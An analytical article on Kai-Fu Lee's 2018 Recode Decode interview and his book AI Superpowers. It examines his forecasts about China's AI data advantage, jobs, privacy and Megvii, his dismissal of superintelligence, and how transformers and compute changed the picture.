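# Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 Recode Decode interview on AI Superpowers

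## Who Kai-Fu Lee is and what the interview covered

On 17 September 2018, the American technology journalist Kara Swisher released an interview with Kai-Fu Lee on her podcast, Recode Decode. Lee, a computer scientist from Taiwan who trained in the United States, had run Google's business in China and now headed Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture capital firm that invests in young companies. His book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* came out on 25 September. Swisher asked him about the book's two forecasts, that China would soon match or overtake the United States in artificial intelligence and that AI would take over a large share of existing jobs in both countries.

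### The running order

The episode lasts 50 minutes and 40 seconds. Recode, the technology news site that produced the podcast, divided the episode into twelve topics and listed their start times in its published notes, *'AI Superpowers' author Kai-Fu Lee* (2018).

| Starts at | Topic | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 00:55 | Lee's background and Google China | 2:37 |
| 03:32 | His reasons for leaving Google | 2:09 |
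| 05:41 | Why American companies had trouble in China | 4:05 |
| 09:46 | Causes other than the government | 2:37 |
| 12:23 | Investing in AI | 6:19 |
| 18:42 | What "AI superpowers" means | 2:33 |
| 21:15 | Data and privacy in China and the West | 4:02 |
| 25:17 | Where AI was heading | 5:00 |
| 30:17 | Lee's view of American technology companies | 2:52 |
| 33:09 | The effect of AI on jobs | 7:01 |
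| 40:10 | Political implications of the changes in jobs | 3:20 |
| 43:30 | Responsibilities of technology's creators and investors | 7:10 |

The lengths are the gaps between starting times, so they include any advertisements, but the proportions are still fairly clear. Swisher and Lee spent about sixteen minutes on China and its rivalry with American companies, spread over five topics. They spent about eleven minutes on the technology, and more than half of that was about investing in it. From 33:09 to the end, they talked about jobs, the politics of job losses, and what the people who build and finance AI owe to everyone else. This took seventeen and a half minutes, a third of the episode.

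The interview followed roughly the same order as the book. The chapters of *AI Superpowers* (Lee, 2018) run from Chinese copycats and China's separate internet through "the four waves of AI" to "the real AI crisis", by which Lee meant unemployment and inequality. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview from the same season, called the book "something of a bait and switch" because the first half is framed as a contest between two countries, and then Lee tells readers not to spend time worrying about who will win. Recode's twelve topics don't include the chapter on Lee's treatment for lymphoma, which was diagnosed in 2013. He credits the treatment with changing his mind about the place of work in a good life.

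Very little of what Lee told Swisher is available in writing. Recode ran an article about the episode under a headline that doctors should become "human connectors" if they wanted to keep their jobs. The Boston public radio station WBUR excerpted the episode a week later in *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* In the excerpt, Lee says AI cannot do creative or compassionate work and predicts that it will take the jobs that require little of either. The other quotations on the WBUR page, including a much-repeated comparison of data with oil, come from WBUR's own interview with Lee and are easy to mistake for parts of Swisher's. No full transcript of the episode appears to be public, but the audio remains online in a feed that Recode's successors now run as Decoder with Nilay Patel. Readers who want Lee's reasoning in print on any subject except jobs have to go to the book or to the other interviews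 he gave while promoting it.

### From speech recognition to Google China

Lee moved from Taipei to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as a boy, studied computer science at Columbia University, and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. His thesis described Sphinx, a program that turned speech into text. It handled a large vocabulary, worked for speakers it had never heard, and didn't require a pause after each word. His supervisor, Raj Reddy, called the thesis "a major breakthrough" in comments to The Wire China, a magazine that published a long profile of Lee in 2025. In *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee*, a 2026 podcast episode, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon introduces him as a pioneer in applying machine learning to speech, which means having a program learn patterns from recorded examples instead of following rules written by a linguist. That method has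 some bearing on what Lee argued in 2018.

Apple hired Lee in 1990 to work on speech recognition, and in 1992 he demonstrated the resulting system, Casper, on American breakfast television with the company's chief executive. After two years at Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, he went to Beijing in 1998 to found a research laboratory for Microsoft. He directed it for two years, then returned to the United States as a Microsoft vice president. According to The Wire China, the laboratory quickly became China's most prestigious training ground for ambitious software engineers.

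Lee next joined Google, after approaching the company himself by writing to Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive. Microsoft sued Lee and Google in July 2005, arguing that he had promised not to work for a competitor within a year of leaving. A judge in Washington state let him recruit staff in China but barred him from working on search or speech until a trial, and the companies settled that December on confidential terms.

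Google's main competitor in China was Baidu, a domestic search company. While promoting the book, Lee described the job in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He said Google's share of the market rose from 9 to 24 per cent during his tenure, "possibly as high as it's conceivably able to go". He also called the job the most frustrating he had held, because Google's values repeatedly conflicted with the Chinese government's requirements.

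The Associated Press (2009) reported Lee's resignation from Google on 4 September 2009. Three days later he announced a $115 million fund called Innovation Works, which he later renamed Sinovation. The venture firm WI Harper was the lead investor, and the Associated Press's *Google China confident despite loss of Lee* (2009) also named the parent company of the computer maker Lenovo among the backers.

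On 12 January 2010, four months after Lee resigned, Google announced that it would stop censoring search results on its Chinese site and acknowledged that it might have to close the site and its offices in the country. Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010) contains the full statement. Google said that hackers operating from China had attacked it and more than twenty other American firms, that third parties had been reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists, and that the authorities had been tightening limits on online speech. In March, it began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored service in Hong Kong (Google, 2010). Google said in its March statement that it would keep research staff and a sales force on the mainland, so the common description of this as Google leaving China is accurate only for its search engine.

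Lee said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he knew nothing of the final incidents but had noticed a "downward spiral" and left before it ended. In 2009 he had given Silicon Valley Watcher a happier reason, that he was following his heart into a role where he could create a great deal of value. Both may be true, but he gave the later account with hindsight. He had probably been planning his next career for some time before he resigned, since a $115 million fund is hard to raise in three days. Swisher spent about two minutes on whether Lee had seen the trouble coming and nearly seven on why American companies in general did badly in China. Lee's answer to the second question became part of his case for Chinese AI.

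### His stake in the forecast

By September 2018, Lee was predicting the success of companies he had invested in. The Recode article that WBUR excerpted reported that his firm, Sinovation, had put more than $600 million into computer vision, machine learning and other forms of automation. The firm managed about $2 billion across six funds, according to AI Frontiers' *Former Google VP Is Building China's Benchmark Capital* (2018), and its holdings included Megvii, a leading Chinese developer of face recognition. If the two figures are comparable, about 30% of the money had gone into AI. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that the firm invested almost exclusively in China and that AI was its largest area of investment.

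A venture firm makes money when later investors pay more for its shares in a company than it did, and what they will pay depends a good deal on what they expect of the industry. Lee therefore stood to gain if people believed either of his forecasts. Many of Sinovation's investors are also Chinese government bodies. For example, The Wire China reports that the finance bureau of the city of Xiamen put in roughly $68 million.

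He was open about all this. Recode's running order lists investing as a topic, and Lee tended to use companies from his own portfolio to show audiences what AI would soon do. At the Council on Foreign Relations he described a $300,000 automatic dishwasher for restaurants and a machine that picks fruit, and said that Sinovation had invested in companies making both. He also described a lending app in his portfolio that approves or refuses a loan in about two seconds and, he said, has far fewer defaults than a bank. His investments don't make his forecasts wrong, and his position gave him a close view of Chinese companies that few American commentators had. But a claim such as the one about defaults is an investor's description of his own investment, and it needs independent support before readers can rely on it much.

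### Deep learning, narrow AI and AGI

Lee's forecasts rest on a particular view of what AI was in 2018, and three terms are needed to follow it.

*Deep learning* is the training of a many-layered neural network on large amounts of data to recognise patterns or make predictions. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers and governed by many adjustable numbers. Engineers give it an example whose right answer they know, measure how far its output is from that answer, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over a very large set of examples until the outputs are usually right for new cases too. The phone feature that gathers every photograph of the same person into one album works this way. The usual remedy for a mistake is more data. In CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing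 artificial intelligence*, a profile of Lee, the engineers' answer to an error over a gray suit is to show the computer a million gray suits.

Lee explained to the Council on Foreign Relations that the networks of his student days had one or two layers, so people had to decide in advance which facts the program should consider, such as income for a loan. With many more layers, engineers can put in all the data they have, and training establishes which facts help the prediction. One fact that helped slightly, and that no loan officer would have thought to ask about, was how much charge the applicant's phone had left. Finding such a faint connection takes an enormous number of past loans, which is why Lee put so much emphasis on data. He added that similar ideas had existed when he was writing his thesis, but there had not been enough data to make them work.

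*Narrow AI* is a system that does one kind of task. For example, a bank's fraud detector can pick out a suspicious card payment among millions of ordinary ones, but it cannot answer a customer's phone call. Lee thought every AI system of 2018 was narrow, including the ones that had beaten champions at the board game Go. He described the technology to IEEE Spectrum as "a really smart pattern recognizer" that could beat people at a given task once someone had supplied the data and a goal to optimise.

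*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, would be a system that could do most of the intellectual work a person can do, including learning unfamiliar tasks. Lee's alarm about jobs did not depend on AGI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "pretty confident" AI would not reach human intelligence within twenty years. In an essay on Sinovation's website, he dismissed superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, as fictional and urged readers to focus on narrow applications, which he said would be enough to replace half of human jobs.

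### How Washington and the press received the book

US senators "devoured advance galleys" of the book, according to The Wire China, which also reports that Lee used a ghostwriter and that the book reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, named it the best book he had read all year in a Politico list published three weeks before the book went on sale. AI4K12's *AI Super Powers*, a page for schoolteachers, quotes him on economic upheaval and the need to prepare for it. The quoted words do not mention an arms race.

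The press was mostly more interested in the contest between China and the United States. In Fortune's newsletter, Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *Data Sheet—How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, opened with the prospect of China overtaking the United States within a decade, called the book provocative, and recommended reading all of it. The Economist's reviewer, in *Business bookshelf*, was less enthusiastic, objecting that Lee assumed Chinese consumers would stay indifferent to privacy, when people may come to resent surveillance as they grow richer, and that thirty years of Chinese capitalism was too short a period to support his comparisons. The magazine still put the book among its best of the year, calling it "thought-provoking, if not altogether convincing". The promotional site AI Superpowers reprints that verdict next to warmer ones in *About the Book*.

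Specialists disagreed about which parts of the book were strongest. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, found the account of Chinese and American companies extremely accessible and informative, but wrote that the chapters on jobs confirmed his belief that computer scientists should leave economics to economists. ITIF's *AI Superpowers* (2018) summarises his review, in which he counts the book as part of a Luddite turn in the West. In *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, an essay for Foreign Affairs that November, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding took nearly the opposite view. They called Lee's treatment of the economic effects excellent, along with his history of the Chinese technology sector, and thought the weakest part was the argument that China would catch up with or pass the United States. That was also the part getting the attention,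 and they worried that it would feed the zero-sum thinking Lee warns against in his last chapter. They did not find the coverage surprising given the book's title and tone, and cited an Economist headline that had reduced the thesis to a prediction that China would prevail.

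## Why Lee expected China to gain from its entrepreneurs and data

By an "AI superpower" Lee meant a country with everything it needs to turn AI into products on a large scale, and he thought only the United States and China qualified. His book, as quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, lists the ingredients: "abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists, and a supportive policy environment". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the two countries would "co-lead" and stay far ahead of everyone else, and in a 2020 interview with Project Syndicate he described a "duopoly". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later used the term too, in a clip on a Brookings podcast, calling the United States an AI superpower and putting China second, substantially behind. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* also finds that only these two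 countries can compete at the frontier, but it lists the ingredients as talent, data, energy and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Lee's list does not include compute as a separate ingredient.

A country could be a superpower in this sense without leading in research. Lee said at the Council on Foreign Relations that China was arguably ahead in making money from AI, although its technology was "still substantially behind". In McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he gave a separate forecast for each of the four "waves" of AI that his book describes.

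| Wave | What the systems do | Lee's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Target advertisements and choose what users see online | United States leading, China catching up |
| Business AI | Find patterns in the records of banks, insurers and hospitals | United States ahead, probably for five years or longer |
| Perception AI | Recognise faces, people and objects through cameras and sensors | China would lead |
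| Autonomous AI | Move about: robots and driverless vehicles | 50-50 |

Lee was therefore predicting a clear Chinese lead in one field out of four, far less than the headlines about his book suggested. He expected China to close the gap elsewhere mainly because of its entrepreneurs and data.

### Founders against salaried managers

Lee's argument about entrepreneurs started from the poor record of American internet companies in China. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2008 these companies treated China as just another market and generally sent salespeople to run it. A manager got promoted by negotiating a low sales target, beating it, and returning to headquarters after two years. The competing Chinese founder might own 60 per cent of his company and, in Lee's description, wanted everyone else to lose. A long price war could make the founder rich but would only hurt the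 manager's figures, so the founder had more reason to take the risk.

In a Davos speech that appears in Pandaily's *Kai-fu Lee*, Lee added that the managers often spoke no Chinese and reported only good news, and that headquarters gave local teams little freedom to adapt the product. Talented Chinese graduates had once wanted to work for foreign companies, but Lee said that by then most preferred Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or a startup.

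Lee acknowledged that many Chinese founders had begun by copying American websites. In BloombergQuint's *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren’t Ready for Chinese AI*, he called this copying "the best training ever" and compared the copycats to a pyramid. Most stay at the base because they never learn to build a good product, while a few learn from each attempt and climb. He gave the example of Wang Xing, who copied Facebook, Twitter and Groupon before building Meituan, a large delivery and services company. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, developed as Tencent kept adding features and dropping the ones that failed, rather than from a single brilliant idea. The Register (2018) reported that he also described founders working "9-9-6 or 9-9-7", meaning nine in the morning to nine at night, six or seven days a week.

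These habits mattered for AI because of the businesses they produced. In their Foreign Affairs essay, Zwetsloot and colleagues illustrate this with two restaurant-review companies. The American company, Yelp, tried delivery, relied mostly on the restaurants' own arrangements, and then went back to reviews only. Its Chinese counterpart, Dianping, built a payment system and a staff of scooter riders. Chinese law protected intellectual property less strongly, so a company that wanted to keep competitors away had to own something expensive to copy. A delivery fleet also produces data on every order and journey, which links Lee's argument about entrepreneurs to his argument about data.

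The obvious objection is that the Chinese government kept American companies out. Swisher and Lee apparently discussed this, because the episode's notes in The Verge's *Recode Decode* (2018) include the heading "It's not all because of the government", which implies that the government was part of the reason. Lee conceded less at Davos, where he said that protectionism might have been a factor years earlier but was "definitely not the case today".

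Preston McAfee, an economist who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, questions this claim in *Review of AI Superpowers*. He points out that Google, Facebook, eBay and Uber had great success everywhere but China, while Chinese internet companies had much less success outside it. If Chinese companies had won at home by being better, he argues, they should also have been flourishing in Indonesia, Iceland or Egypt. Later events weakened part of this objection. By January 2025, The Wire China reports, Lee could cite TikTok and the shopping apps Temu and Shein as Chinese products with customers around the world. But their success doesn't explain why American companies failed in one large market and hardly anywhere else.

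Lee's explanation works well for shopping and taxis but poorly for search and social media, where censorship mattered most. eBay and Uber were free to operate in China, and they lost to Taobao and Didi. But China has blocked Facebook since 2009, and Google withdrew its search engine after a dispute over censorship and hacking. A better local manager could not have solved either problem. Lee's explanation also leaves out the indirect benefit to WeChat, which grew in a market from which the government had removed its largest foreign competitor.

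McAfee also doubts that ruthless competition made Chinese companies stronger. Lee describes fraud and dirty tricks with what McAfee takes to be some admiration, and McAfee replies that such competition produces companies like Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting. This seems too harsh as a prediction about Tencent or Meituan. The objection is stronger for sales abroad, where a European company choosing an AI supplier may worry about weak courts and a government that can interfere at will.

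Lee gave the Chinese government a secondary role, which he described at the Council on Foreign Relations as setting the tone. When he started his fund, he had to wine and dine the parents and fiancées of engineers to persuade them that joining a startup was respectable. A national campaign for entrepreneurship made that unnecessary within about five years. After the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI plan in 2017, banks bought more software from his companies, although he knew of no central funding that came with the plan. Zwetsloot and colleagues found the book too optimistic about state projects. For example, a semiconductor fund that other analysts had put at $150 billion had invested only $12 billion since 2014. This is a fair objection to the book's defence of government spending, but it doesn't address Lee's remarks about attitudes.

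### The tenfold estimate

Lee considered data China's most important advantage. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that a Chinese company has three to four times as many users as an American one (the breadth of its data) and records three to four times as much about each of them (the depth). Multiplying the two gives 9 to 16, which he rounded to ten. He concluded that a Chinese company with equal skill and funding would probably collect ten times as much data "and therefore build better AI".

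The figure for breadth is about right if both companies serve only their own country. Andrews (2019), in *Mending China's Data Fences*, puts the number of Chinese internet users at 900 million, around three times as many as in the United States. But the largest American companies serve most of the world, and Lee conceded to IEEE Spectrum that Google probably had more users than Tencent. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford and a co-author of the Foreign Affairs essay, told Andrews that companies like Facebook had the advantage in breadth and Chinese companies had the advantage in depth. If the American company has twice as many users, the breadth factor is one half, and even with Lee's figure for depth, the Chinese company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

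Lee answered that data from similar users is more useful. He told IEEE Spectrum that Google's data from Estonia might not help it in India, so a company might do better with rich data on people who share a language and habits. This is reasonable, but it is a problem for Chinese companies that want to sell abroad. McAfee noticed that it also conflicts with the argument about entrepreneurs. If China is so unusual that only local companies can succeed there, data about Chinese customers will be nearly useless for services anywhere else. At Davos, Lee had said that users in Southeast Asia, India, South America and the Middle East have habits similar to those of Chinese users. If so, Chinese data would still be useful in at least those regions.

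As evidence of depth, Lee said in CBS News' *China's greatest natural resource may be its data* that people in China ordered takeaway food 10 times as much as Americans, made 50 times as many mobile payments, and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. If these are national totals, dividing by three or four gives the difference per user, which is about three times for takeaways, close to his estimate of depth, and about fourteen times for mobile payments. However, the payments figure counts only mobile payments, and Americans who pay by credit card leave a record too. McAfee estimated that Visa's transactions were similar in scale to those of WeChat Pay. He judged China's advantage in financial data "modest or non-existent", partly because two companies, Tencent and Alipay's owner, held nearly all the mobile payment records.

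Even those two could not use all their data. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite Tencent insiders who said the company struggled to combine data from its own departments, for bureaucratic as well as technical reasons. Lee himself told McKinsey that in most areas of business, Chinese data was not yet fully digitised or organised. Chinese companies could therefore collect ten times as much data and still have a much smaller advantage in the data their engineers could use. The government has since created official markets where companies can trade data, the first in any country according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy*.

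### Whether ten times the data makes better AI

In a passage of the book that Zwetsloot and colleagues quote, Lee claims that for a company with enough computers and capable engineers, "the quantity of data becomes decisive". How much the data matters depends on how fast a system's errors fall as it gets more data. Ding told Andrews that more data brings diminishing returns beyond a certain point.

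If the error rate *E* depends on the number of examples *D* as *E* = *c* × *D*^(−0.1), where *c* is a constant, then ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a drop of roughly a fifth. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee gave the example of a lender that had made a million loans, of which 3 per cent went bad. If the default rate followed this formula, it would fall to about 2.4 per cent with ten million loans and 1.9 per cent with a hundred million. Halving the original rate would take 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. The power of 0.1 is only an example, and the actual value differs between tasks. With a power of 0.3, ten times the data would cut errors in half.

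On ten million loans, a reduction of a fifth, from 3 to 2.4 per cent, means about 60,000 fewer defaults, so Lee was right that a company could make money from a larger collection of records. But the advantage is too small to call "decisive". A competitor with a tenth of the data could catch up by finding a method that made a fifth fewer mistakes, and Lee granted that the Americans were better at finding methods.

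McAfee adds that the advantage of having more data depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge labelled fifty years ago is nearly as useful for training as one labelled today. News data loses half its value in less than a day, and people who searched for a pickup truck last year have probably stopped looking. In web search, where people constantly want new things, every company is short of fresh data, and the one with the most users has an advantage. Labelled photographs accumulate, so a smaller company can eventually collect enough.

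Both the formula and McAfee's examples assume that the extra data is relevant to the task. A payment record typically contains an amount, a time, a buyer and a seller. A program can learn from millions of these records to spot fraud or guess who will repay a loan. A translation program needs sentences it can match by meaning across two languages, and a system that reasons through legal or mathematical problems needs text in which people have done so. Ten times as many payment records would add almost no relevant data for either system, so the predicted improvement is close to zero. Chat messages would be more useful than payments, but a company would need permission to read them.

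Lee himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that deep learning works in "one single domain" at a time, which is the premise of this objection. If so, data also has to be counted one domain at a time. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that having the most mobile phone users does not help with driverless cars. He adds that Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven more miles in simulation than on real roads, so some developers can generate part of the data they need. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, likewise denied that data was "a general-purpose resource".

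Zwetsloot and colleagues press this point furthest in their Foreign Affairs essay. They say China indisputably has more data, and they accept that Chinese companies will be hard to beat at predicting which news stories Chinese readers want or at recognising faces in street surveillance footage. But they also quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought big data "overhyped" because many problems never produce a large data set. Their main complaint is that Lee compares data to oil, as if it could be used for any purpose, and hardly explains why an advantage in consumer apps should alter the balance of power between countries, when records of takeaway orders, for example, have no obvious military use.

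As evidence of results, Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that the world's most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision, face recognition and drones were all Chinese. But valuations reflect what investors expect, and he was one of the investors. It is also unclear from valuations how much of the companies' worth came from data rather than from cheap engineers, a large home market or police contracts. Face recognition supports his argument best, because the data is directly relevant to the task. It also gave people the most reason to object to how companies and the government obtained the data.

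### Privacy, safety and convenience

Lee's estimate assumed that Chinese companies could go on collecting data. He told McKinsey that most Chinese users would give up some privacy for convenience, which made data easier to acquire. He was more careful at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that Chinese consumers were beginning to ask for privacy and that selling personal data was already a crime. He described privacy as a knob to turn with care because it is connected to convenience, safety and social good. He said that, as a cancer patient, he would gladly donate his medical records to research but would not want strangers to see photographs of his family, and that a city with a lot of crime might reasonably accept more cameras. He thought the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was "too simple a knob".

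Lee's medical example is a good one, but in it he chooses to share his data, unlike someone who walks past a police camera or must hand over a contact list before an app will open.

Six months before the episode, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, made a blunter version of this argument in China. Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People ‘Less Sensitive’ About Privacy?* (2018) reports that he told a Beijing conference on 26 March that Chinese people were "more open and less sensitive" about privacy and would often trade it for convenience, safety or efficiency. Users of the social network Weibo called him shameless. Some people thought he was stating facts, including a Beijing resident who pointed out that users of Baidu's maps seemed happy to disclose their location.

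The surveys Andrews collected suggest that opinion was changing. In 2013 the Boston Consulting Group found that 50 per cent of Chinese respondents thought it important to be cautious about sharing personal information online, compared with 75 per cent in other countries. By August 2018, a survey by Tencent's own research arm found that only 4 per cent of respondents had no worries about data privacy and 35 per cent were constantly anxious. People had moved their savings onto their phones, and theft had become more costly. An artist in Wuhan bought thousands of people's details online for a few yuan each and displayed them across a gallery wall until the police closed the exhibition.

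Under Chinese guidelines that took effect in May 2018, companies were to obtain explicit consent and collect only the data a service needed. Around that time, one investigation found that 95 of 200 Chinese finance apps requested access to users' text messages. The guidelines carried no penalties, but the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue for serious violations. DP Tribune's *Former President of Google China Warns of Overinterpretation of China’s Tech Regulations* (2021) reports that in September 2021 Lee defended Beijing's tighter regulation of internet companies as necessary to protect consumers, though three years earlier he had counted light regulation among China's strengths.

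These rules limit companies much more than they limit the state. Ding similarly says that public debate in China is robust about abuse by companies but not by the government. In his review, Atkinson of ITIF noted that the Chinese government helps with data collection. Lee told CBS News that he thought the internet and commercial data was too vast and too raw for anyone in the government to be mining it. This is not very reassuring, because Lee's own business was finding value in large amounts of raw data.

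### Megvii

Sinovation invested in Megvii, a face-recognition company, in 2013 and 2014. On 1 May 2019, Human Rights Watch published a report linking Megvii to police surveillance of a Chinese ethnic minority. A month later, according to FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question*, Human Rights Watch corrected the report to say that the police app contained Megvii's code but the code did not work. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist that October anyway, and Megvii let its application to list in Hong Kong lapse, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records. Megvii denied taking part in repression. Xiao Qiang, who studies the Chinese internet at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Wire China that Lee's investments in surveillance companies made him "a player in Chinese digital authoritarianism".

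Lee's replies have been general. In 2019 he told the American documentary series Frontline that AI could serve good or evil, and that balancing safety against individual rights was "a tricky issue, for every country". When Elizabeth Economy of the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether he discussed the limits of repression with Chinese officials, he said that no government consulted him on anything. That may well be true, but it did not answer her other question, which was whether he was concerned about AI as a tool of repression.

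In September 2020 Lee caused a second controversy with remarks about the source of Megvii's data. Mo (2020), in *Kai-Fu Lee’s Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition*, reports that Lee told a Beijing forum that Sinovation had helped the young company find partners, including the payments group Ant and the selfie app Meitu, and that Megvii had collected face data from them. All three companies denied it. Lee apologised and said the partnerships had involved no sharing or transfer of users' data. Sinovation said the partners had run Megvii's software on their own servers and the data had never left those servers. If the correction is accurate, Megvii's start was less intrusive than Lee first described, and the company had less access to other companies' data than his argument about China's data advantage suggests.

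## Whether AI had moved from discovery to implementation

Lee thought scientists had already made the main discoveries in AI and success now depended on applying them, which favored China with its data and entrepreneurs. His forecast for China depended heavily on this view, because if important new methods were still to come, a country with better researchers could overtake one with ten times the data. The same view explains why superintelligence worried him so little.

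### One breakthrough in sixty-two years

Lee made his fullest argument that AI had moved from discovery to implementation at the Council on Foreign Relations. In sixty-two years, he said, AI had seen only one real breakthrough, deep learning, which was ten years old. Another might come in the next ten years, but he didn't know how likely that was. Companies could make money by applying deep learning to one industry after another, and this work needed many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. Among perhaps a thousand "super experts", he said, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one. But China had more of the hundred thousand or so ordinary experts, and far more of the million people with some working knowledge.

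He described the same division of labour on Lex Fridman's podcast, saying that a Chinese engineer would ask for more data, clean it up, and probably spend less time thinking about new algorithms. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Dr. Kai-Fu Lee*, Lee fully agreed with the host's suggestion that if all AI research stopped that day, the world might need ten or fifteen years to apply what it already knew.

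He also told the Council that his premise "may very well be wrong", and that a new breakthrough would probably put the United States in the lead. His forecast for China therefore depends on there being no major breakthrough in research, a condition that most coverage of the book left out.

There was little evidence for the premise. If breakthroughs arrive at random and at a steady rate, one breakthrough in sixty-two years implies about a 15 per cent chance of at least one more in the next ten, which fits Lee's guess. But a single event is weak evidence about a rate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from under 1 per cent to about 59 per cent. The rate had probably also risen, because far more people and money were going into AI in 2018 than in 1970.

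Lee's count of one breakthrough is also open to dispute. For his doctorate, he used a statistical method, the hidden Markov model, to reach 96 per cent accuracy on a speech task where programs built from experts' rules had reached 50 or 60 per cent at best. In *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee*, he recalls that people saw this as a big breakthrough, yet his count leaves it out. Perhaps he meant only discoveries that change many fields at once. That is a reasonable standard, but researchers can usually apply it only years after a discovery.

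### Four waves of one technology

The four waves in Lee's book describe how deep learning would spread if he was right. They differ mainly in where the data comes from. Internet AI came first because people label data whenever they click on something. Business AI uses records that companies already kept but had treated as a cost. Perception AI has to record things that nobody had recorded before, so that a hospital can notice when a patient falls or a shop can charge customers for the items they pocket. Autonomous AI, the fourth wave, adds the ability to move.

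None of the waves requires a new discovery. The list also has no obvious place for a program that writes essays or software on request, which is what most people came to mean by AI after 2022.

Lee's most precise forecast was about driverless cars. He told the Council that they might be 1 per cent safer than people at launch, 80 per cent safer after five years and 90 per cent safer after ten. After fifteen years, he said, people probably wouldn't be allowed to drive. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its own published safety data, from many millions of driverless miles, shows roughly 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

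Lee was therefore about right, on a question where most forecasts of the time did badly. But the figure is an average over the whole period, so it does not show whether the cars improved with data as he described. It also covers only the kinds of road where Waymo had chosen to operate. The ban on human drivers looks much less likely to happen on time.

### Why he dismissed superintelligence

Lee applied the same premise to AGI. He told the Council that newspapers reported one AI breakthrough after another, and that some writers extrapolated from these reports to machines taking over. But he thought the reports all described new uses of a single algorithm. He compared it to electricity, which made thousands of inventions possible without becoming an electricity 2.0 or 3.0 that took over the Earth. He saw "no engineering evidence" that superintelligence was coming, and promised to write another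 book if he ever saw robot overlords. He didn't rule out superintelligence, because a scientist a thousand years ago would have seen no way for humans to fly.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a list of applications as evidence of general intelligence, but it is weaker against someone who expects new methods, because Lee had just admitted that he could not predict those. Yet he was confident that human-level AI was more than twenty years away. That confidence is consistent with his admission only if human-level AI needs several breakthroughs, or one very large one. He may have believed that, since he told Voices in AI that machine learning did not suit common sense, strategy or thinking across domains, but he gave no argument that many pieces were missing.

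Lee's twenty-year forecast runs until 2038, so it can't be judged yet. The claim that AI works in only one domain at a time has already proved wrong. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay from Foreign Affairs, describes the same models writing and debugging code, querying databases, analysing spreadsheets, and translating and summarising documents.

### What transformers changed

These models are transformers, neural networks that take in a whole passage at once. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give every other word and combines their information accordingly. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network learns to give "trophy" a high weight when it processes "it". Earlier language networks processed words one after another, which made the work hard to divide among many chips, whereas a transformer can process all the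 words of a training passage in parallel.

Engineers train a transformer by having it predict the next word and correcting it when it is wrong. Ordinary text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. This removed two of the limits Lee had described, the need for labelled examples and the restriction to one domain. It also made China's data advantage less useful, since the main training data was now text, much of it on the public internet.

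Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017, fifteen months before Lee's conversation with Swisher. If the transformer counts as a breakthrough, AI had already had two when Lee counted only one. He could reply that a transformer is just another deep neural network, with the same layers and the same way of correcting errors. But in that case AI could change enormously without a breakthrough, and he was still wrong to think that only implementation was left.

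The improvement came mostly from size. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The AI Balance of Power* that "scaling laws" describe how performance rises at predictable rates with the size of the model, the data and the computing power. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* the number of words or pieces of words in the training text. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, therefore takes a hundred times as much computing. Many companies could collect the text, but few could pay for the chips, and compute became the scarce input.

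Lee had seen something similar as a student. He told Mitchell that he had asked his supervisor for a lot of data and could use the idle time of about twenty workstations, which was "phenomenal compute power" for the 1980s. He credited his result to both the data and the compute, but he left compute out of his 2018 list of ingredients for an AI superpower.

### Chips and export controls

The American lead is largest in compute. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of linked AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. The essay on QOSHE counts by company and finds that American firms control about 70 per cent of AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent.

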